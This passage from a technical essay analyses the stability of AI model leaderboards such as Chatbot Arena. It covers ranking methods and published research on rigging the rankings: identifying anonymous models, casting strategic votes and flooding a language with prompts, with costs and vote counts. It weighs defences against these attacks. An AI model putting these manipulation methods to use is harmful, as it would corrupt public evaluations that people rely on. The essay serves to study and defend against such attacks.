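| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench, expert raters | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

Arena's leader was easy to displace because the top two models had close scores. When all the second-placed model's battles were excluded, changing the leader required removing 38 of the remaining votes. Lower places could be even easier to change, as removing a single vote changed which models were in the top ten.

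Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because it uses expert raters, mostly graduate students, and 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-Bench also compares only six models, so the gaps between them may be wider. It was much more stable than Arena even with an AI judge, so the expert raters can't be the whole explanation.

In slides for a conference talk, Huang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data would change it. This test is strict for a leaderboard with many models. In the Arena data, 1% of the votes is 575, about a third of the average model's battles. Comparing the number of removed votes with the number of battles per model is more informative. Changing the leader required removing votes equal to about 0.1% of an average model's battles on Arena and 8% on MT-Bench with expert raters.

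### Removing, reversing and adding votes

The perturbation framework compares removing votes with reversing their results and adding new ones. These are the smallest numbers it found that change the leader:

| Data | Removed | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human voters | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Arena, AI judge | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| MT-Bench, expert raters | 92 | 46 | None found up to 5% of votes |

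Reversing a vote is the most efficient change because it both removes a result and adds the opposite one.

The framework changed the ranking by removing five of the Arena votes, but Huang and colleagues did so by removing only two. On WebDev Arena, the framework removed 179 votes and they removed 18. A high number may therefore mean only that the search missed a smaller set of votes.

Most of a ranking can be stable even when a few votes can change first place. Reversing 30 carefully chosen Arena votes changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models, judging by the rank correlation reported in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*.

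### What a confidence interval covers

A confidence interval estimates how much a score would vary if the site had collected a different random sample of votes from the same mix of users and prompts. It doesn't account for manipulated votes or an unrepresentative mix of users. It also doesn't show how few votes would have to change to reverse a result.

Huang and colleagues show that removing votes at random affects the ranking differently from removing targeted votes. When they removed 1% of the Arena votes at random, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, or about 57 votes, it stayed first in 97. On each of the other datasets, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials when they removed 1% at random.

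The two kinds of uncertainty are still related. If a model has had $n$ battles against equally strong opponents, removing one of its losses raises its score by about $347/n$ points. Its standard error, as before, is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, so removing $\sqrt{n}$ losses raises the score by about one standard error. With 3,000 battles, that is about 55 losses.

Two surprising losses would change the score of a model with 3,000 battles by only about half a point. The gap between Arena's top two models was therefore probably much smaller than the margin of error, and their confidence intervals would already have shown that first place was undecided.

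With enough votes, a lead can be statistically significant and still depend on a small share of them. Suppose two models have 57,477 direct battles and one wins 50.41% of them. That lead is significant at the 5% level, but removing about 470 of the leader's wins, or 0.8% of the votes, would erase it. If the votes are a fair sample, this isn't a reason to distrust the result, but a small one-sided bias would be enough to produce the same lead.

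Taking confidence intervals into account makes a ranking harder to change. On Arena, Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 votes to change the group of models statistically tied for first place. The perturbation framework's stricter test required the lower-ranked model's whole interval to end up above the higher-ranked model's, which took 13 times as many changes on average as swapping their scores.

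### Why votes between other models matter

Under Bradley–Terry, a model's score depends on how strong its opponents are, so a vote between two other models can change it. Suppose model T has met only C, R has met only D, and C has also met D. Each pair has split 100 votes evenly, so all four models have the same score. Ten more wins for C over D put C 32 points ahead of D. T is still level with C, and R with D, so T now leads R by 32 points even though nobody has cast a new vote on either.

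A single vote of this kind has less effect on a leaderboard with more links between models, but many such votes can still change the ranking. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated adding 20,000 manipulated votes to Arena's voting history. The target model rose five or six places even when none of those votes involved it.

By contrast, every vote that Huang and colleagues removed from the Arena data involved at least one of the two models that swapped places. The findings are compatible because a vote involving the target model usually has more effect, but the target appears in only about 1.6% of randomly chosen battles among the simulation's 129 models.

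### How far manipulation can move a model

Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 strategic votes, or about 10%, to the Arena data they had used in their tests with copied models. The largest rise was 20 places, and 23 models rose by more than ten. Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 votes, or under 2% of the total. These results assume that the manipulator always recognises the anonymous models, which makes the attack stronger than it would be in practice.

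The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. This matches the earlier formula, in which a model with $n$ battles needs about $gn/347$ extra wins in even battles to close a gap of $g$ points. The average model on Arena's text leaderboard had about 43,000 battles in November 2026, so it would need roughly 870 extra wins to close a seven-point gap, ignoring Arena's weighting and style adjustments.

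Getting those votes would take many more battles, because the site chooses the models. If it drew pairs at random, a given model would appear in about one battle in 214, so 870 votes would require about 186,000 battles. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found a similar difference in simulations on an older Arena dataset:

| Change in rank | Manipulated votes | Battles needed to cast them |
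|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Lower-ranked models generally have fewer votes, so their ranks are easier to change. Arena's developers, who worked with the researchers, said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the real leaderboard.

### Which defences help

Hiding the models' names is not enough to prevent vote manipulation. Researchers who worked with Arena could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a target model had written an answer. They estimated that an attack would cost about $440 on a site with no other defences. Arena already had bot protection, limits on each user's activity, and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and more bot tests.

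Verified accounts are probably the most useful defence, especially combined with a limit on battles per account. With a limit of 50, the 45,000 battles in the table would require 900 accounts. Requiring a phone number would make those accounts expensive for a manipulator and add little work for an honest user, although it might also change who votes. Fleisig and colleagues also recommend stopping users from viewing many battles without voting, because a manipulator could otherwise wait for useful pairs. None of these measures would stop someone who could pay many real people to vote.

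Checks for unusual voting can catch crude manipulation. In simulations by Min and colleagues, suspending users who repeatedly gave the same response cut the gain from one simple strategy by 80%. But a manipulator can avoid detection by voting more like other users. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes adding random noise to the published scores, so that anyone who imitates the public ranking can be detected. The noise also makes the ranking less accurate, which is a serious drawback on a leaderboard where many models are only a point or two apart.

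Automatically discarding surprising votes is a worse idea. Min and colleagues tested a filter that rejects a vote if the winner had less than a 30% chance of winning. Their strongest strategies still gained six or seven places, down from nine or ten with a much looser filter. The filter would also distort the results of honest votes. If a model wins 75% of its battles against a rival, the filter would reject every loss and the model would appear to win them all.

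A leaderboard can also publish figures on its own stability, but a single overall score would hide important differences. The perturbation framework averages the stability of first place, of the confidence intervals and of the whole ranking. Arena and MT-Bench score almost the same on this average (0.656 and 0.662), although 18 times as many votes had to be removed to change the leader on MT-Bench.

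It would be more useful to publish, for each pair of neighbouring models, the smallest number of vote removals found to reverse their order, that number as a share of the two models' battles, and the confidence interval for the gap between them. Staff could examine the most influential votes for signs of abuse, but should remove them only under rules that ignore which model benefits. If the order remains fragile, they can collect more votes. The framework's estimates can help them choose which pairs of models to compare. In tests, choosing pairs this way reduced uncertainty about a selected model more, on average, than an Arena-style method did.

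### Would majority rules do better?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that no reasonable voting rule can prevent all manipulation, but some rules may require more manipulated votes than others to change the ranking. None of these studies tested a majority rule, so the comparison is based on how the rules work.

Under ranked pairs and Schulze, votes on other pairs can reverse the order of two models only when there is a cycle. This removes much of the indirect influence that Bradley–Terry allows, but cycles are likely among closely matched models with few votes.

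Under majority rules, the order of two models may depend on very few direct votes. Pairs on Arena's text leaderboard have about 100 votes on average, and removing three of the winner's votes would reverse a 51–49 result. Under Bradley–Terry, closing even a two-point gap would take about 250 votes for a model with 43,000 battles. Majority rules are therefore probably more sensitive than Bradley–Terry to a few careless votes or errors in the data.

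Deliberate manipulation may still be harder under majority rules, because the voter can't choose the pair. If the site drew pairs uniformly, a given pair would appear about once in 91,000 battles. A manipulator would need about 270,000 battles to cast three votes on it, compared with about 53,000 to cast the 250 votes needed under Bradley–Terry. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models typically have an equal chance of selection, with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and users' experience. Steering battles towards close pairs would give manipulators more chances to vote on them but would also bring in more honest votes.

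One clear advantage of majority rules is that the stability of a Condorcet winner is easy to calculate. A Condorcet winner whose narrowest win is 60–45 stays first under every Condorcet rule until someone removes or adds at least 15 votes, or reverses at least eight. To find out which rule is harder to manipulate lower down the table, researchers would have to repeat the simulations with ranked pairs or Schulze on the same votes, and count both the battles and the votes a manipulator needs.

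## Deciding how much each kind of prompt counts

If a leaderboard counts every vote equally, a surge in coding prompts can change the ranking even if no model changes and every vote is sincere.

Suppose three models have the win rates below on coding and writing prompts. The last three columns pool the votes, with coding prompts making up 10%, 30% or 70% of each pair's battles.

| | Coding only | Writing only | 10% coding | 30% coding | 70% coding |
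|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 42% | 43.3% | 45.9% | 51.1% |
| A against C | 75% | 38% | 41.7% | 49.1% | 63.9% |
| B against C | 65% | 46% | 47.9% | 51.7% | 59.3% |
| Ranking | A, B, C | C, B, A | C, B, A | B, C, A | A, B, C |

Each model leads at one of the three shares. B leads at 30% coding, though it isn't the best model for either task. A different ranking rule wouldn't change this, because Bradley–Terry, ranked pairs and Schulze all give the orders in the bottom row when every pair has the same number of votes.

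### Strategic prompting

A manipulator can also change the mix of prompts by asking many questions of a kind that suits one model, then voting honestly. Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic prompting. The manipulator doesn't need to recognise the anonymous models to do it.

The researchers tested this on the same Arena data, with 55 models, as in their other attacks. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest and added up to 10,000 copies of existing battles in that language, about 10% of the total. Models rose by up to 15 places. Reka Core went from 33rd to 18th with prompts in Hungarian, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 38th to 23rd with prompts in Croatian. Grouping prompts by skills such as creativity and mathematics moved models up by as many as 14 places, and staff would find extra maths prompts harder to spot than extra Croatian ones. When the researchers first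 added ten copies of a helpful model, the largest gain was 45 places, though only nine models gained more than ten places.

The language results probably overstate what real prompts would do. A language needed only 20 battles to qualify, so the experiment could repeat each battle 500 times, including any won by luck. In the researchers' regression, the strongest predictor of a large gain was having few battles in the model's best language, which is what luck would produce. The skill groups were presumably much larger, which makes the 14-place gain better evidence.

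The attack also takes more work on a large leaderboard. Ten per cent of the votes on Arena's text leaderboard would now be over 900,000 battles. Leaderboards with about 100,000 votes are easier to attack, and in the experiment some ranks began to change after only 500 added prompts.

### Category rankings and fixed weights

The simplest remedy is to publish a separate ranking for each kind of prompt, as Arena does for coding and several other categories. Extra coding prompts then can't affect the writing ranking. The operator defines the categories, and readers decide which ranking matters to them. Within a category, the most common kinds of prompt still count most.

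Narrow categories can have too few votes for a stable ranking. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that only 0.6% of Arena prompts concerned SQL, a language for querying databases. They estimated that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, which would take around a million votes overall. Arena now has over nine million votes, but they are spread across 427 models. If the SQL share hasn't changed, each model averages about 260 SQL battles, and its score has a standard error of more than 20 points.

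An operator who wants a single overall ranking can fix the weight of each group in advance. Each battle then gets the weight

$$\frac{\text{chosen share of its group}}{\text{actual share of its group}}$$

If coding makes up 70% of the votes but the operator wants it to count for 30%, each coding battle gets a weight of 0.43 and each writing battle a weight of 2.33. These weights turn the last column of the table back into the one before it. If some pairs of models are compared mostly on coding prompts, the operator has to calculate the weights separately for each pair. With weighting, more coding prompts make the coding results more precise without giving them more influence.

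The operator chooses the weights and should publish them before seeing which models they favour. Fleisig and colleagues suggest weighting groups evenly, but even weights can give tiny groups too much power. If 100,000 votes were spread across 40 languages, each language would count as 2,500 votes, so in a language with only 20 votes, one careless vote would count as much as 125 unweighted ones. An operator can avoid this by merging small groups or requiring a minimum number of votes. A manipulator could still flood one part of a group, for example by asking only maths questions in Croatian.

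Fleisig and colleagues also propose a version of Bradley–Terry without fixed groups, in which similar prompts and answers share their influence, so each additional one adds less. They give the mathematics but no test results.

### Scores that depend on the prompt

Prompt-to-Leaderboard, or P2L, goes further and predicts a separate ranking for every prompt. Frick and colleagues took small language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and replaced the part that writes text with one that outputs a score for each of 130 models. They trained them on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. For a prompt $z$, the predicted win rate is

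$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid z) = \sigma(\theta_i(z) - \theta_j(z))$$

P2L is Bradley–Terry with scores that depend on the prompt. To rank models for a particular user, P2L takes a list of that user's prompts, averages the predicted win rates for each pair of models, and fits ordinary Bradley–Terry scores to the averages. Suppose A leads B by 400 points on one prompt and the two are tied on another. A's predicted win rates are 91% and 50%, which average about 70%, so A's overall lead is 151 points. Averaging the two leads would give 200 points.

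Whoever supplies the prompts decides how much each kind counts. If a company uses a sample of its customers' questions, a large increase in Hungarian prompts on Arena won't change how much Hungarian counts for that company.

P2L predicted votes much better than a single ranking did. On 41,507 votes kept out of training, it improved on the ordinary leaderboard by several times as much as that leaderboard improved on random guessing. By contrast, the flexible models that Bakshi and colleagues tested, which did not use the prompts, barely improved on Bradley–Terry. These results suggest that ignoring the prompt hurts Bradley–Terry's predictions far more than ignoring cycles does.

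P2L also needs few prompts to describe a category. For Chinese and for mathematics, 100 to 250 prompts were enough for its averaged ranking to match the category's actual votes nearly as well as possible. These prompts need no votes of their own, though P2L had already learned from many votes on similar prompts. An unusual use, with few similar prompts in the training data, would be a harder test.

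In January 2025, the researchers entered P2L on Arena as if it were a model. For each prompt, it returned the answer of whichever of 34 models it predicted would do best. All four versions of this router outscored the best single model, Gemini-exp-1206, which had 1364 points. The best version reached 1389. The four shared 8,616 votes, so each score had a standard error of roughly 7 points, and the highest score is probably a slight overestimate. But the fact that all four versions came out ahead is good evidence that the best model depends on the prompt.

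The main drawback of P2L is that nobody can check its rankings by counting votes, because they come from a trained model's predictions. The leaderboard's operator also has to retrain P2L whenever a new model arrives. Since P2L assumes Bradley–Terry within each prompt, it can't represent a majority cycle on a single prompt.

### Letting a game choose the weights

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes Nash averaging, in which nobody has to choose the weights. The method uses an imaginary game where one player picks a model and wants a high score, and the other picks a task and wants a low one. Each player can choose at random, with any probabilities. A model's rating is its average score across the tasks, with each task weighted by the probability that the second player picks it at a Nash equilibrium.

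Suppose three models get these scores out of 100 on a coding prompt and a writing prompt:

| Model | Coding | Writing | Average | Average with a second copy of the writing prompt | Equilibrium rating, with or without the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 53.3 | 55 |
| B | 30 | 70 | 50 | 56.7 | 55 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 46.9 |

A has the higher average score, but duplicating the writing prompt puts B ahead. In the game, let $q$ be the probability that the prompt player picks the coding prompt. A's expected score is then $40 + 40q$ and B's is $70 - 40q$. The prompt player minimizes the higher of the two by making them equal, at $q = 3/8$, where both models score 55. C would score only 46.9, so the model player never picks it.

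If a second copy of the writing prompt is added, the prompt player still uses writing prompts 5/8 of the time, divided between the two copies in any proportion. All three ratings stay the same. The number of copies makes no difference because a prompt gets weight only for its effect on the scores.

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to add every available task without worrying about overlap. They tried the method on 54 Atari games and found that humans tied for first place with the best programs. They concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs.

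### Adding a third player

With two players, the prompt player tries to make models fail, so useless prompts can get a lot of weight. In the example, if we added an impossible prompt on which every model scores 0, it would get all the weight and all three models would tie at 0.

Liu and colleagues avoid this with a three-player game. The king and the rebel each pick a model, and the third player picks a prompt. The king gains when its model gives the better answer. The prompt player gains when either answer is clearly better than the other, so an impossible prompt earns it nothing. The rebel gets the opposite of the king's payoff, but takes the maximum loss if it picks the same model as the king. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose on average by always playing that model instead of following the equilibrium.

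A game with three players can have many Nash equilibria that rate the models differently. *Deviation Ratings*, by Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), solves this with a looser kind of equilibrium, the coarse correlated equilibrium, which lets the players coordinate. A referee draws a prompt and two models from a joint distribution and tells each player what to play. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain on average by ignoring the referee and always making the same choice.

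A model's deviation rating is the average change in payoff from always playing that model. It is never above zero, and higher is better. Many equilibria exist, so the method chooses among them in steps:

1. Find the equilibrium that makes the largest of these changes, across all players' choices, as low as possible.
2. Fix the ratings that determine this limit.
3. Repeat for the remaining choices until every one has a rating.

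Each step is a linear program that a computer can solve efficiently. Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings are unique and that adding a copy of a prompt or model never changes them.

In the example with only A and B, suppose each model player's payoff is its own score minus the other's, and the prompt player's payoff is the absolute difference between the two scores. The referee then uses the writing prompt 60% of the time and gives both players B. It uses the coding prompt the other 40% of the time and randomly gives one player A and the other B. A player who always used A would gain 50 points in the 20% of cases where the referee would have assigned it B for coding, but would lose 30 points in the 60% of cases with the writing prompt. A's rating is therefore $0.2 \times 50 - 0.6 \times 30 = -8$. A player who always used B would lose 50 points in the 20% of cases where the referee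 would have assigned it A, so B's rating is −10. A ranks first, and adding copies of either prompt doesn't change this.

### Tests on language models

Liu and colleagues tested their method on 500 difficult Arena prompts with answers from 17 models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of models eight times on each prompt, making about 544,000 judgements in all. On the original prompts, the equilibrium ranking was similar to the Elo ranking, though a few models moved one or two places.

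The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. By 250 copies, it had fallen well down the Elo ranking. Even with 500 copies, it stayed first in both equilibrium rankings, which used a Nash equilibrium and a coarse correlated equilibrium. Because Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, its first place is weak evidence of quality, but the comparison between ranking methods is still informative.

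The guarantee covers only exact copies, so a further test used near-copies, made by adding small random changes to the results. Adding up to 1,000 of these prompts changed the equilibrium rankings only gradually, while the Elo rankings were again badly skewed. But the random changes were at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Rewording a question could easily change the results much more, so this test is weak evidence about how the equilibrium method handles paraphrases.

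Liu and colleagues also simulated developers who aim for a high rating. Developers who pursued a high Elo rating concentrated on the skill most common among the prompts. Those who pursued a high equilibrium rating improved a wider range of skills, because the prompt player could use a neglected skill to separate the models.

Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, using results from August 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first. Each did well on different tasks, with Claude strong at writing code and Gemini at summarising. Average scores and Elo gave almost the same ratings as each other, and neither produced this tie.

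Arena couldn't apply these methods directly to its votes because the methods need results for every model on every prompt, and only two models answer each Arena prompt. Comparing every pair of the 427 models on one prompt would take 90,951 battles. Liu and colleagues say their method can handle tens of thousands of prompts but only tens of models on ordinary hardware. An operator could use broad groups of prompts instead of single ones, but would then have to choose the groups.

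### Problems with equilibrium ratings

The most serious objection is that equilibrium ratings don't depend on how often people ask each question. Suppose a company has 99 coding prompts for every writing prompt. In the earlier example, A averages 79.6 on that workload and B averages 30.4. Nash averaging still ties them at 55, and deviation ratings put them only two points apart. Lanctot and colleagues also object that ignoring copies of a task removes any way to mark it as important. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that their method "removes control from the user".

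Ignoring copies also doesn't prevent strategic prompting. A manipulator can't gain by repeating a prompt, but may gain by adding a single new one. Suppose A leads B by 50 points on a benchmark of 99 coding prompts. Under Nash averaging, adding one writing prompt would erase that lead. With average scores, it would reduce the lead only to 49.2 points.

As a compromise, the prompt player in the two-player game could choose the weights only within limits. If coding must make up between 40% and 80% of prompts, the prompt player would choose 40%, and A would lead B by 56 to 54. Extra copies would still have no effect, and a rare type of prompt could not decide the ranking. Someone would have to choose the limits, but this is easier than agreeing on exact weights. Khalaf and colleagues used a similar idea to handle uncertainty about the mix of users.

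The choice of equilibrium can greatly affect the ratings. In the game with 17 models, Liu and colleagues found 80 equilibria in which every player always makes the same choice. In each of them, a single prompt determines the outcome. Five prompts play this role across the 80 equilibria, and the king's model is Gemini 1.5 Pro for two of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for two and Gemini 1.5 Flash for one. The researchers also computed 128 equilibria with random choices, each with different ratings. To select one equilibrium, they start from an even spread of choices that counts copies once and follow a path from there. Of the 128, the selected equilibrium was the safest for players who couldn't be sure which one the others would follow. That is a sensible way to choose, but a buyer has no obvious reason to care about it. Deviation ratings have a clear advantage here because they are unique.

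Even a unique rating can change sharply after a few votes, just as a maximal lottery can. Nash averaging has a version without prompts that closely resembles the lottery, with the log-odds of winning as the payoff. In an example equivalent to one from Balduzzi and colleagues, model A beats model B 82% of the time, B beats model C equally often, and A and C are almost level. If C is very slightly ahead of A, all three models get the same rating, but if A is very slightly ahead, B is rated about 260 points below A on Arena's scale.

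Ties are also common. In the two-player game, every model that the model player sometimes picks must have the same rating, because otherwise the player would drop the weaker ones. A tie can be fair when each model is best at something, but it doesn't help a buyer who needs one model for one job, for whom category scores would be more useful.

Equilibrium ratings are therefore most useful for fixed benchmarks, where the number of questions on each topic may reflect how easy they were to write more than what people need. They can also show which prompts separate the leading models. For a public leaderboard, fixed weights are easier to explain and to challenge. A company that has its own prompts should use them.

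### Whether repeated prompts are evidence

In voting theory, independence of clones applies only to candidates, and a voter who agrees with earlier voters should still count. If 99 people prefer A and one prefers B, A should win. A rule that ignored repeated ballots would count one ballot for each side, and if it treated the candidates alike, it would have to declare a tie. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that discarding repeated votes goes directly against the spirit of social choice theory, but they argue that an open leaderboard needs to do it because anyone can submit the same prompt many times.

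The disagreement is about what a prompt represents. If it represents someone's need, SQL should get more weight when more people ask for help with it. If it is a test question, repeating it may make the result more precise but doesn't test anything new. Equilibrium ratings treat prompts as test questions, so repeated votes can improve the estimate for a prompt without giving it more weight.

On an open site, a repeated prompt might come from many people with the same problem or from one person pasting it repeatedly. The operator can't tell which from the text alone, but verified accounts can help. The operator could limit how much one person's battles on similar prompts count, then add up the votes across people as usual. A thousand SQL questions would still keep their full weight if each came from a different user.

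## Ranking models for users who disagree

Bradley–Terry, Borda and the majority rules all rank models from the table of pairwise win rates. That table doesn't show whether the users who dislike one leading model also dislike the others. In the six-model example from Haghtalab and colleagues, the split and mixed electorates produce the same table. The first three models alphabetically suit everyone in the mixed electorate, but in the split electorate none of them suits the 40% of users who rank the models in reverse alphabetical order.

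The two electorates need different rankings. In the split electorate, a ranking that begins with *a* and *f* gives every user their favourite within two tries. In the mixed electorate, the same ranking would put *f* second even though every user ranks it fourth.

No rule that uses only the table can avoid this problem. Suppose there are at least 12 models, every pair is tied, and a rule picks a top ten. The users might form two equal groups with opposite rankings, and each group's favourite might be a model that the rule left out. Half of all users would then prefer one excluded model to the entire top ten. The table would be the same whichever two models were the favourites, so it doesn't show which two to include.

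More votes of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two electorates, but several votes from each user would. In both electorates, 40% of users prefer *f* to *a*, 40% prefer it to *b* and 40% prefer it to *c*. In the split electorate, the same 40% prefer *f* to all three, while in the mixed one nobody does.

### Local stability

Aziz, Elkind and colleagues (2017), in *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections*, introduced a test for this kind of exclusion, which Haghtalab and colleagues apply to leaderboards in a slightly different form. A set $W$ of $k$ models is *locally stable* if no more than $1/k$ of users prefer the same outside model to everything in the set. The stability ratio is the smallest $\gamma$ for which

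$$\max_{x \notin W}\; P(\text{a user prefers } x \text{ to every model in } W) \le \frac{\gamma}{k}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the set fails. A ranking is locally stable if its top $k$ models pass for every $k$. For the alphabetical ranking, the two electorates give these results:

| Top of the ranking | Limit | Largest group preferring one outside model, split electorate | Ratio | Same group, mixed electorate | Ratio |
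|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 100% | 40% | 0.4 | 40% | 0.4 |
| *a, b* | 50% | 40% | 0.8 | 20% | 0.4 |
| *a, b, c* | 33% | 40% | 1.2 | 0% | 0 |
| *a, b, c, d* | 25% | 40% | 1.6 | 0% | 0 |
| *a, b, c, d, e* | 20% | 40% | 2.0 | 0% | 0 |

The ranking fails from the top three onwards in the split electorate and passes everywhere in the mixed one.

Local stability is a weak requirement in some ways. Aziz and colleagues point out that if all users agree, a set with the best model and the worst of the others still passes, because it includes everyone's favourite. Local stability also entitles a large group to only one model. A stronger condition, proportionality for solid coalitions, gives groups places in proportion to their size when their members rank the same models above all others. In the split electorate, it would require a top five of *a*, *b*, *c*, *e* and *f*, with two places for the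 minority.

Under the stronger condition, a group loses its claim if even one member ranks an outside model among the group's favourites. In *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, Micha and Kizilkaya (2026) offer a version in which the group loses at most one place for each such model. They also give fast algorithms that meet this version at every length of a ranking, but the algorithms need every voter's full ranking. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that even if each user could rank any $k$ models, a leaderboard couldn't reliably check whether its top $k$ meets the original condition.

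### Finding a stable list

To find a nearly stable set, Haghtalab and colleagues adapt a method from Jiang, Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Approximately Stable Committee Selection*. The original needs full rankings, while the new version asks each sampled user for a limited number of comparisons. To choose $k$ models, it works roughly as follows:

1. *Find a stable lottery.* This is a way of drawing a set of $k/2$ models at random so that, averaged over the draws, hardly more than $2/k$ of users prefer any given outside model to the whole set.
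2. *Choose one of the sets.* Pick the set in the lottery that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied. A user is satisfied if their favourite in the chosen set is at least as good as their favourite in about a quarter or more of the random draws.
3. *Remove the satisfied users.* At most about a quarter of users remain.
4. *Repeat for the others.* Each new set is half the size of the last, until the list has $k$ models.

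The resulting stability ratio is at most slightly above 16. Among users satisfied in the first round, those who prefer any given outside model make up at most $8/k$ of the population. The next set is half as large, which doubles the limit, but only a quarter of the users are left, so the second round adds at most $4/k$. The third adds at most $2/k$, and the sum of these limits approaches $16/k$.

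To produce a full ranking, the researchers compute sets of models of size 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then list the sets one after another, leaving out models already listed. Models added from the same set appear in arbitrary order, and the limit on the ratio rises to about 64. A second method adds one model at a time for the users who are still unsatisfied, but it has no comparable guarantee.

These guarantees are too loose to help with a short list. A ratio of 16 guarantees nothing for a top ten, because $16/10$ is more than 100% of users. With a ratio of 64, even a top 100 could leave 64% of users preferring the same excluded model. No algorithm can guarantee perfect stability, since Jiang and colleagues give examples in which every set of the required size has a ratio close to 2. The case for the method therefore depends on how well it works in practice.

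### A simulation based on Arena votes

Haghtalab and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because the method chooses which models each user sees and so couldn't be tested directly on recorded Arena votes. They took the top 20 models and the 20 largest prompt categories from a 2025 Arena dataset, and fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to each category. Each simulated user had one category's ranking with random changes.

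When the changes were small, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed local stability for the top four and top five. With moderate changes it failed only for the top five, and with large changes it always passed, because no big group of users agreed closely enough to object. Both new methods passed at every length and every size of change.

The failures were fairly mild. When the changes were small, the category shares and leading models that the paper lists imply that about 28% of simulated users preferred one excluded model. That is about 1.1 times the 25% limit for the top four and 1.4 times the 20% limit for the top five.

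That model was a March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the final Gemini 2.5 Pro was already first in the overall ranking. The preview led two categories, which together supplied 30% of the users. The final Gemini 2.5 Pro came second in one of these categories, and a version of ChatGPT-4o that ranked second overall came second in the other. So most of the users counted as excluded had their second choice in the overall top two.

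In the sample rankings with small changes, the new methods moved the preview up from sixth place to second or third. This satisfies local stability, but someone trying the top three would probably learn more from a different company's model. Local stability treats a slight preference for an older version the same as a strong dislike of the whole list. An operator could reduce this problem by treating versions of one model as a single entry. The order of two similar versions within a category may also be partly due to chance, but the simulation treats it as real disagreement between users.

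### Collecting enough votes from each user

The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list. In one simulated run, the method that joins sets together sampled 39,080 users, with a median of 24 comparisons per user and a maximum of 95. The method that adds one model at a time sampled 74,150 users, with a median of five and a maximum of 45.

Few Arena users vote that often. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) found that only 115 of the 13,383 users in an early Arena dataset had voted in at least 25 battles. They fitted a separate ranking for each of these users and compared each with the overall ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.43 using Elo and 0.04 using Bradley–Terry.

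Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that aggregate rankings fail most users, but noise could explain much of the gap. These users averaged about 59 prompts each, spread over up to 20 models, so a few votes could greatly change a model's place in one person's ranking. The large difference between the two scoring methods on the same votes is another sign of noise. Simulating 115 users with identical preferences and the same number of votes would show how far noise alone lowers the correlations.

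Real disagreement can also have little effect on a ranking. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts with crowd workers who had judged the same answers from six models. On the 2,885 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, yet they ranked the six models identically. Jha estimates that with 20 models spread over the same range, at least one would almost certainly change place. This estimate counts even the smallest difference between rankings, and it doesn't measure whether a large group is left without a model it likes.

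Haghtalab and colleagues' method also has difficulty with inconsistent users, because it assumes that each user has a fixed ranking. Arena users usually write a new prompt for each battle, and someone's favourite model for coding may not be their favourite for poetry. This can hide a group that the method is supposed to find. Suppose each user in the split electorate picks their preferred model in only 80% of battles. A supporter of *f* would then choose it over *a*, *b* and *c* in three separate battles only 51% of the time. The 40% minority would look like about 21% of users, well below the 33% limit for a top three.

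A leaderboard could instead recruit a panel and ask each member to compare many models on the same few prompts. This would provide enough votes per person and make the choices easier to interpret. The panel would need to resemble the site's users, which is hard to check if the site knows little about them. The HUMAINE leaderboard, from which Khalaf and colleagues also took votes, records each voter's age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation. An operator can use such records to check whether a list serves known groups. Repeated votes from the same people can also reveal groups that nobody thought to define.

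### Portfolios of rankings

A leaderboard could also publish several rankings instead of one for everyone. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) looked for a small portfolio of rankings that would suit most votes. They used 89,193 Arena votes with a clear winner, plus ties, on 52 models in 116 languages. Besides the global ranking, they fitted Bradley–Terry to 388 groups of votes, defined by language, language family, task or a combination.

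A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the actual winner at least a chosen probability of winning. The simplest algorithm starts with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most votes not yet covered. With that probability set at 65%, five rankings covered more than 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. The five came from votes on Thai prompts, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic coding and Romanian domain knowledge.

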